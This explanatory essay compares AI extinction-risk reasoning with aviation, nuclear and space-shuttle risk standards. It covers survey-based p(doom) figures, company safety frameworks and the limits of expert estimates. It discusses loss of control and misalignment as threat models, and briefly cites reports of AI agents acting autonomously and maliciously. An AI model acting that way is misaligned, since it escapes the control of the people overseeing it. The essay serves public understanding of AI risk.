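# What comparisons with planes, nuclear power and pandemics show about reasoning on AI risk

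## What does the question about boarding a plane with a ten percent crash risk claim?

Some AI researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. People who share this worry often explain it by comparison with more familiar dangers. The best-known comparison is the question of whether you would board a plane that had a ten percent chance of crashing. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology and known for the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, made the question popular in March 2023, when they gave a talk in San Francisco to what Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma* calls a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers.

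In the talk, Harris and Raskin reported that half of AI researchers saw at least a ten percent chance of humans going extinct "from our inability to control AI". They compared this to a plane that half its engineers think has a ten percent chance of crashing with everybody on board, and asked, "Would you get on that plane?" They made the same comparison in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Raskin also put it to the NBC presenter Lester Holt, who answered "Leave me at the gate!", according to the transcript posted as *Video Link* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

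The comparison returned in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic in protest. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed the researcher's warning and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* said that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from "a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor". It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. By 30 November the question was the headline of a newsletter, *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026), which paired it with a Nobel laureate's estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

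In 2023 the ten percent figure came from an anonymous survey, but by 2026 it usually came from one well-placed person.

### Where the number comes from

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

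Everyone surveyed was asked to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. About 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero.

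AI Impacts then asked random subsets of respondents about extinction more directly. In one group, the median answer was a 5% chance that further progress in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In another, the median was a 10% chance of the same outcome arising from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

Harris's wording matches the version about control. A median of 10% means that at least half of those who answered said 10% or more, so "half" is correct. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, that only 162 people answered that version, so "half of AI researchers" was literally about eighty people.

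That is less damaging than it sounds, because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, and with 162 people the sampling error on a share of one half is only about eight percentage points either way. The choice of figure is a bigger problem. The talk used the highest of three medians, which was for extinction through losing control of AI. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts suggested that the reversal was noise, or that the more specific story felt more probable to respondents.

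Retelling the survey as a plane crash also narrowed the outcome. "Disempowerment" covers futures in which people are alive but have permanently lost control of their affairs, and a plane crash has no equivalent of that. Holt's broadcast stayed closer to the survey, referring to "nearly half" of researchers and an "extremely bad outcome". Other versions departed further from it. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) describes the respondents as researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to". PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* uses the mean instead of the median and asks whether you would join a test flight that engineers give a 14% chance of crashing.

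"Half of the researchers who answered" would have been fair in 2022. A year later it was at the top of the range. In October 2023 the same team surveyed authors from six publication venues and got 2,778 responses. The results depended on the wording:

| What respondents gave a probability for (2023) | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, as one of five options | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
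| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within a hundred years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The averages differed even more. The mean for the "extremely bad" option was 9%, whereas *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2% on the question in the second row. Largely the same kind of people were judging nearly the same outcome. Perhaps they gave the worst outcome a lower probability when they had to divide 100% among five options. Whatever the reason, the estimate is rough, because it nearly doubles with the format of the question.

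The other worry is that the people who answer may be unrepresentative. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, and speculates in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, which is good evidence that a motivated minority did not produce that figure. It can't show that the 85% who never replied would have agreed, and Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates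 that nobody should treat as highly reliable.

Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, give lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 of them gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. The AI experts in that study gave 3%.

Later surveys have not replaced these numbers. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, a tenth of those contacted. Over three quarters thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Field asked whether the experts agreed with statements and did not ask for probabilities. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked the audience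 of a Harvard book event on AI extinction for a probability. The median among 89 people was around 50% before the event and 70% after it, but people who choose to attend such an event are poor evidence of what researchers think.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People differ on what counts as doom and on the time frame. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, collects examples. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave a 20% probability to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in that time. Either figure could be reported as his p(doom). The 46% figure is closer to what philosophers call an existential risk, which includes extinction and any equally permanent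 loss of humanity's prospects.

The expert estimates Field cites range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that a figure such as Hubinger's sounds scientific and lends authority to what would otherwise be a wild claim.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a plane, a reactor or an AI system. Risk also depends on what stands in the way of it. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula,

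R = H × E × V,

in which H is the probability of the hazard, E the value of what is exposed to it and V how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For a flight all three are fairly clear. For AI, Benthall complains, the exposure may be every human life from now on, but nobody has said precisely what the hazard is, because "AI" is such a loose word.

An estimate of risk doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5% can disagree about whether to go ahead, because one of them expects more benefit from AI or minds the danger less. People can also agree that any risk above 1% is too much and disagree only about whether AI exceeds that limit. The plane question assumes a ten percent risk and is about whether to accept it, so it doesn't answer someone who thinks the true risk from AI is one in a million.

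Individual risk is the yearly chance that one exposed person dies, while societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill a random tenth of the world's eight billion people this year, and another has a 10% chance of killing all of them. In both cases, each person's chance of dying is 10% and the expected number of deaths is 800 million, but only the second hazard could end humanity. A passenger at the gate is thinking mostly about individual risk, whereas people worried about AI fear the second kind of hazard.

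### The argument in steps

Harris and Raskin asked a question and left the audience to draw the conclusion. Written out, the argument would be:

1. You would refuse a flight that had a ten percent chance of crashing.
2. Building advanced AI carries at least a ten percent chance of killing everyone.
3. No difference between the two cases makes the risk from AI easier to accept.
4. So you should refuse AI, at least until the risk is far lower.

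Hardly anyone will dispute the first premise. The second seems weaker, given the problems with the survey's numbers, but the argument can survive a much smaller figure. Few people would board at 5%, or even at the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is about one crash in 260 flights. (Official aviation standards are far stricter still.) *If Anyone Builds It* similarly argues that even 5% would be far more than is needed to justify shutting down the whole field. Correcting "half of AI researchers" therefore does little to weaken the argument. Showing that the researchers' answers are not really estimates would weaken it more. Axios notes that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, which is not what an engineer means by a crash risk.

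The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the plane question leaves unstated. A passenger who doesn't board loses an afternoon and catches a later flight. A patient may accept a dangerous operation because the alternative is worse, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases may see AI the same way. Other differences count against AI, because a passenger can choose not to board and a crash leaves the rest of the world alive. Anyone who accepts the numbers but rejects the conclusion has to explain which differences matter and how much.

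Critics of AI worry have an argument of the same shape:

1. You put up with the risks of nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.
2. By your own standards, those risks are comparable to the risk from AI.
3. No difference between the cases justifies demanding more caution about AI.
4. So your demand for special caution about AI is unjustified.

The charge is that people worry about one hazard while ignoring another that is just as bad by their own standards. Its first premise is about particular people and may be false of them. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called for treating extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Signing a one-sentence statement takes little effort, however, and people do choose what to worry about. The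 mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that until recently his "anxiety of choice" was climate change, a subject he had thought about much more.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion follows less neatly than it does for the plane. Someone who judges like cases differently can become consistent by changing either judgment. Nobody will start boarding planes with a ten percent crash risk to be consistent, so in the plane argument the judgment about AI has to change. But someone who neglects nuclear war can become consistent by worrying more about nuclear war, without changing their view of AI.

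### Three uses of the comparison

Sometimes the plane is only there to make an abstract number vivid, and Holt's reply shows how quickly it can do that. This works as long as the number is right and the picture adds nothing misleading. But the picture suggests that the ten percent is like an engineer's estimate of crash risk, based on knowledge of the machine and the record of earlier flights. It also places the danger in the aircraft at the gate, while AI researchers mostly fear systems more capable than today's. Axios' Boeing version is closer to that fear because it refers to the next generation of aircraft.

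PauseAI uses the comparison to support a larger claim. Its test flight appears on a page arguing that humanity should act now, and a reader who would refuse the flight is meant to refuse superintelligent AI as well. Whether this argument from consistency succeeds depends on the third premise.

Critics can also use the comparison to accuse people of hypocrisy. They may ask why anyone who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction still works at a company building AI, or why someone so frightened of AI never mentions nuclear weapons. Logicians call answering a claim by pointing out that the speaker doesn't live by it tu quoque, Latin for "you too". The accusation may be deserved, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, just as a plane doesn't become safer when an engineer boards it after warning everyone else not to.

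## How much risk do aviation, nuclear power and AI companies officially accept?

The plane question relies on a passenger's gut reaction to a ten percent risk. Regulators need a firmer standard to approve aircraft and nuclear plants, and since the 1960s they have written down how much risk they will accept. Some of their figures are per flight hour and others per year, and some measure the risk to one person while others measure the risk of an accident. Anyone comparing these figures with a p(doom) has to convert them first.

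### Aviation's one-in-a-billion rule

In the United States, an airliner's manufacturer must show that every "catastrophic failure condition" in its systems is "extremely improbable". This means any failure, or combination of failures, that would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft. The guidance for showing this, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), comes from the Federal Aviation Administration. It translates "extremely improbable" as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Milder failures may happen more often:

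| Severity of the failure | Effect on passengers | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion |

The limit applies to each failure condition separately, and not to the aircraft as a whole. British regulators arrived at it in the 1960s, when they were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde:

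1. Severe accidents were happening about once in every million flight hours.
2. Roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which makes one per ten million hours.
3. A new design should do no worse than that.
4. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

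European regulators admitted in older guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, that they had assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily". They started from the accident record of the day and divided it by this convenient round number. The derivation did not take into account what passengers would accept.

The FAA writes that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". Meeting them by calculation isn't enough for approval, because the design must also ensure that no single failure causes a catastrophe. If experience indicates that such a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't make the design acceptable.

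In practice, airlines had 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026). Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. One large crash can greatly change a year's figures (Air India 171 accounted for 241 of those deaths), so the five-year average is a better guide. From 2021 to 2025, there was an average of one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

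Some people survive fatal accidents, so IATA also calculates a "fatality risk" that accounts for the share of people on board who died. It averaged 0.12 per million flights over the five years, or about one in 8.3 million, and is the closest figure to a passenger's chance of dying on a given flight. The plane in the question is more than 800,000 times as dangerous.

The one-in-a-billion rule is set per flight hour, so comparing the accident record with it means converting flights to hours. If a flight lasts two and a half hours, as in one of the FAA's worked examples, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is one per 14 million hours. That is about seventy times the limit for a single failure condition. The accident rate can be this high without airliners breaking the rule, because the rule covers one cause at a time and only faults in the aircraft's systems. Crashes also come from pilots'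 mistakes, weather and, in several cases in 2025, rigid obstacles near runways.

Accident rates also vary by region. African airlines averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights over the five years, about fifty times the North Asian airlines' average of 0.18.

Certification also misses some mistakes. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software was working as designed, and the mistake was in its specification. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, the industry's standard. That is true only if "failure" means that the software departed from its specification.

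### British and American limits for nuclear plants

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors two levels for each kind of risk. A new plant's risk should be no higher than the upper level. Between the two levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Below the lower level, inspectors need not ask for more, although the operator still has a legal duty to make reasonable improvements.

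People usually quote these levels as one in 10,000 a year, above which the risk is unacceptable, and one in a million a year, below which it is broadly acceptable. In the ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), they limit the chance that a particular member of the public dies. For accidents, that person is a hypothetical neighbour most at risk from all the facilities on the site combined. Workers have a higher upper limit of one in 1,000 a year, which includes the effects of radiation during normal work.

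Most of the targets are guides for inspectors, and only two of the upper levels, both for radiation doses, are legal limits. An older plant that exceeds one of the other upper levels can sometimes keep running if the operator shows that nothing practicable would reduce the risk in the short term. ONR then expects a plan to reduce the risk, and considers shutting the plant down.

A separate target covers accidents at the site that cause 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual, counting deaths in the UK in the hundred years after the accident. The total chance of such an accident should be no more than one in 100,000 a year, and ideally no more than one in 10 million. Both levels are ten times stricter than those for the death of a single neighbour. The reasoning goes back to a 1990 report on the planned Hinkley Point C power station.

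In its 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead set safety goals relative to the risks people already face. For people living close to a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer caused by the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about five in 10,000, so the first goal works out at roughly one in two million a year, and the second is roughly one in 500,000.

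These goals are for the average person near the plant, whereas the British figures are for the person most at risk. American regulators also use a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. The British upper limit is the same number, but it is for deaths, and core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. The core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, but the containment building kept most of the radiation inside.

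### What AI companies have instead

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, following commitments they made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. If a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as seriously helping someone make a biological weapon, the company is supposed to have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. One of OpenAI's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

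A threshold of this kind determines when precautions start. Unlike the aviation and nuclear figures, it doesn't specify what probability of catastrophe is acceptable once those precautions are in place.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, such as a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year.

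The companies did even worse at justifying departures from industry norms, with scores that were "almost universally 0%". Scores were equally low for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to take, though Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to research and industry forums.

Several companies specify a level of harm but not the probability of it they would accept. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. ONR's target for large accidents also begins at 100 deaths, but it includes a yearly probability. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and it gives no probability either. Google DeepMind writes that its thresholds for misalignment, in which an AI system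 pursues aims its developers didn't intend, are only exploratory and have no explicit criteria for accepting risk. Most people who quote a ten percent chance of extinction are thinking of misalignment.

Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had reserved the option to judge their safeguards by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the risk if another company had already built something equally dangerous without equivalent safeguards. Boeing could not get a weaker safety standard by pointing out that another manufacturer's aircraft was unsafe.

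There is reason for some caution about the scores. They measure published documents, so a careful company that writes little down would do badly. Several of the researchers who did the scoring had also helped write the proposal that the criteria come from, and they describe the criteria as aspirational. Companies also change their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version the researchers had assessed and moved away from its commitment to pause unilaterally.

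There is also a reasonable case for capability thresholds, because a company can test whether a model helps with a weapon but has no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders then find it hard to notice if standards slip. In ordinary risk management, an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable, before it analyses the risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established frameworks of this kind and may undermine them.

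### Laws and proposed limits

Levy and Perl reviewed AI rules in the European Union, China and the United States, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and found that none of them defines acceptable risk in numbers either.

A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agrees to define measurable tiers of risk in advance and to justify how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin and not go ahead if the risk is too high. But the tiers are based on what a model can do, estimates of risk are optional, and each company chooses its own cut-off. California's SB 53 goes further on enforcement by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, which gives developers some reason to keep their frameworks vague.

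Levy and Perl would have a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and engineers test whether a system meets it. This is attractive because it separates a political decision from a technical one. However, their test estimates how often small random changes to an input lead an AI system to a wrong answer, and it excludes deliberate attacks. It suits automatic braking in a car much better than the possibility of people losing control of AI altogether.

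Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has asked AI companies to prove that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million. He was commenting on a Future of Life Institute assessment of the companies in December 2025, and described this limit as in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. It is stricter than any of the nuclear figures above, including ONR's one in 10 million for an accident with 100 deaths. One would expect a stricter limit, since losing control of AI could be far worse than a reactor accident.

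Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies calculate the Compton constant, the probability that the race to build advanced AI ends in loss of control. They named it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who, according to the writer Pearl Buck, would have called off the first atomic bomb test if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. That figure is for a single event, so it isn't directly comparable with Russell's, which is a risk per year.

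### How a ten percent chance compares with these limits

Evan Hubinger's estimate was a chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. If the yearly risk p is the same throughout, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives

p = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same answer, but the shortcut gets worse as the risk grows. A 50% chance over a decade is 6.7% a year, and not 5%.

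The same conversion works for the survey estimates that came with a time limit. (The AI researchers' figure includes disempowerment, so it isn't purely a risk of death.)

| Estimate | Per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 | Compared with 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.05% | 105 times | 10,500 times |
| 5% within a hundred years (AI researchers, 2023) | 0.051% | 5 times | 510 times |
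| 3% by 2100 (AI experts, 2022) | 0.039% | 4 times | 390 times |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.0049% | Half | 49 times |

A ten percent chance over ten years is therefore roughly 100 times the British upper limit, 10,000 times the lower one and a million times Russell's limit. It is about the same risk as taking 240 average flights every day, while a risk of one in a million a year is about the same as taking eight flights a year.

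The result depends heavily on whose estimate we use. The superforecasters' figure falls between the two British levels, a range in which ONR would let a plant run while pressing the operator to make it safer. By their estimate, AI does not exceed the nuclear limit for individual risk.

Spreading the risk evenly over the years is also questionable. ONR warns that annual averages are inappropriate when a risk is high for a short time, and the danger from AI may be concentrated around the first systems that people can't control. In that case the risk in the worst years would be well above the average.

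The larger omission is that these two British limits are for individual risk, so they don't reflect whether everyone would die at once. ONR's target for accidents that kill 100 or more people is a closer match. A risk of 1.05% a year is about 1,000 times that target's upper level and 100,000 times its lower one. Even the superforecasters' estimate is five times the upper level.

But ONR wrote this target for reactors, so it sets the same limit for an accident that kills 100 people and one that kills eight billion. We could extend it by keeping the expected number of deaths constant. A one in 100,000 chance of 100 deaths is an expected 0.001 deaths a year. For an event that kills eight billion people, that would mean a limit of about one in eight trillion a year. Nobody could verify such a figure, and Russell's limit is 80,000 times higher. Even one in eight trillion gives no extra weight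 to human extinction.

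## Can an expert's guess about AI be compared with a crash rate?

Evan Hubinger's ten percent can be converted into the same units as an airline's safety record, but the airline figure is a frequency, calculated by counting accidents over millions of flights. With different luck, 2025 might have had five or eleven fatal accidents instead of eight, but not eight hundred. AI has never caused an extinction, so Hubinger's number can't be calculated that way. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

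Decision theorists call a choice with known odds a decision under risk, and one with unknown odds a decision under uncertainty. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, contrasts a gambler at roulette with an explorer entering an uncharted jungle. The gambler can calculate the odds. The explorer knows about the tigers and snakes but can only guess how likely they are to attack, and the jungle may contain dangerous species that nobody has heard of. Hansson thinks risk analysts too often behave as though they were in the casino, and calls this the "tuxedo syndrome". The odds of a plane crash are now known almost as well as the odds at roulette, but experts can only guess at the odds of extinction from AI, which may also involve dangers nobody has thought of.

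### The case for ignoring the estimates

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard figures like Hinton's. They reason that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that nobody has any of these for extinction from AI.

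Past cases help us estimate a risk only if they resemble the new case. A car insurer can look up the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

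Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried the method anyway in 2023 and got probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The answer depends on what AI is compared with. Comparing it with the arrival of a more capable species suggests a risk of several percent, while comparing it with known extinction threats such as asteroids suggests about 0.005%. Converted to yearly rates, the bottom of the range is well within the British limit of one in 10,000 a year for someone living near a nuclear plant, and the top is nearly forty times the limit.

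A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these estimates because asteroids are a purely physical system, unlike technological progress and governance.

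Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on judgement. In the 2022 study that compared AI experts with superforecasters, the two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

A good record on other questions can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Showing that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone who routinely rates one-in-a-million risks at 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

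This is the most convincing part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, but it undermines low estimates too, since no record shows that a forecaster's "one in a million" is right either. They suspect that most errors are overestimates, partly because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because high estimates are the ones people use to justify restricting AI.

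They oppose such restrictions because they think a state shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say governments should prefer policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. Shendruk was still citing their essay in September 2026, when she called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign".

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on these particular probability estimates, but they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) nonetheless accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief.

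Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends using such probabilities in policy, partly because they show over time who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to forecast what AI will be able to do next year, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it doesn't rebut their point about rare events. A reader's comment under their essay is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk, and the reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

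### Early estimates for the space shuttle and nuclear reactors

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) answers the general objection by arguing that AI differs from other hazards only in degree. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested numbers based on expert judgement, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost with its crew of seven shortly after launch in January 1986.

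In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates that people at NASA had made before the accident. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

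Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. On the engineers' figure it was 22%, so a single accident was strong evidence for the engineers' figure over the managers'. Even the engineers had been too optimistic. collectSPACE reports that a later NASA study put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. At those odds, NASA had only a 7% chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss.

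A cruder method, counting past failures, would have done better. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The shuttle had two such boosters, which doubles the rate to about 1 in 12. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, because the raw count included new designs whose faults engineers had yet to find, but the shuttle was itself a new design. The close match with the later study is partly luck, because that study covered every cause of loss, not only booster failures. An imperfect reference class can evidently be useful, though other rockets resemble the shuttle far more than extinct mammals resemble people facing AI.

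There had also been warnings on earlier flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber seals that later failed on Challenger. The erosion was only a third as deep as the erosion that broke a seal in tests, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, and that a dangerous system usually shows trouble before it fails. AI may also show trouble before it fails. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor saw little evidence that could change anyone's mind about extinction, but Axios now reports cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Such incidents don't give us a rate of extinction, but they are evidence about whether people can control these systems.

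Nuclear regulators had less experience to draw on but used a more systematic method. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, and one official wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. None of the roughly 50 large plants operating in the United States had melted its core, so the study's team traced the chains of failures that could lead to a meltdown, estimated the probability of each step and combined them. The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of a reactor's operation and thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

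In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether this figure was too high or too low, but were certain that the study had understated the margin of error. One difficulty was that a single cause, such as a fire, can disable several safety systems at once. If two valves each have a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year, the chance of both failing is 1 in 250,000 only if the failures are independent. On the other hand, the study didn't account for operators improvising their way out of trouble. Science Applications, Inc. concluded in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study had most likely overstated the risk, by a factor of 12.

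Later experience suggests the opposite. A book chapter, *General Conclusions*, counts 11 core meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,300, which is about fifteen times the study's rate and outside its margin of error. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) likewise finds that the accident record rules out the industry's calculations with very high confidence. The comparison with the 1975 figure isn't entirely fair, because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors, which have had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in about 4,000 reactor-years. If the study was right, there was roughly an 18% chance of at least one by now, so even after half a century the American record alone can't show that the estimate was wrong.

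In both cases, the official figure turned out to be too low. But these estimates are a biased sample, because people remember them for the accidents that followed. Experts have also raised false alarms. Hansson recalls a 1969 letter in *Nature* warning that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the water on Earth and end life. Polywater turned out not to exist.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

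Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very low estimates are often too low. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it means one in a billion if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

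(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is generous, too. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do, and many flawed papers never get retracted.

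The Reactor Safety Study calculated a probability of about one in a billion per plant per year for its worst accident, which would cause 3,300 early deaths. By this reasoning, nobody should have believed that number. Aviation's one-in-a-billion rule has the same weakness, which is one reason it makes sense for the FAA to demand more than a calculation.

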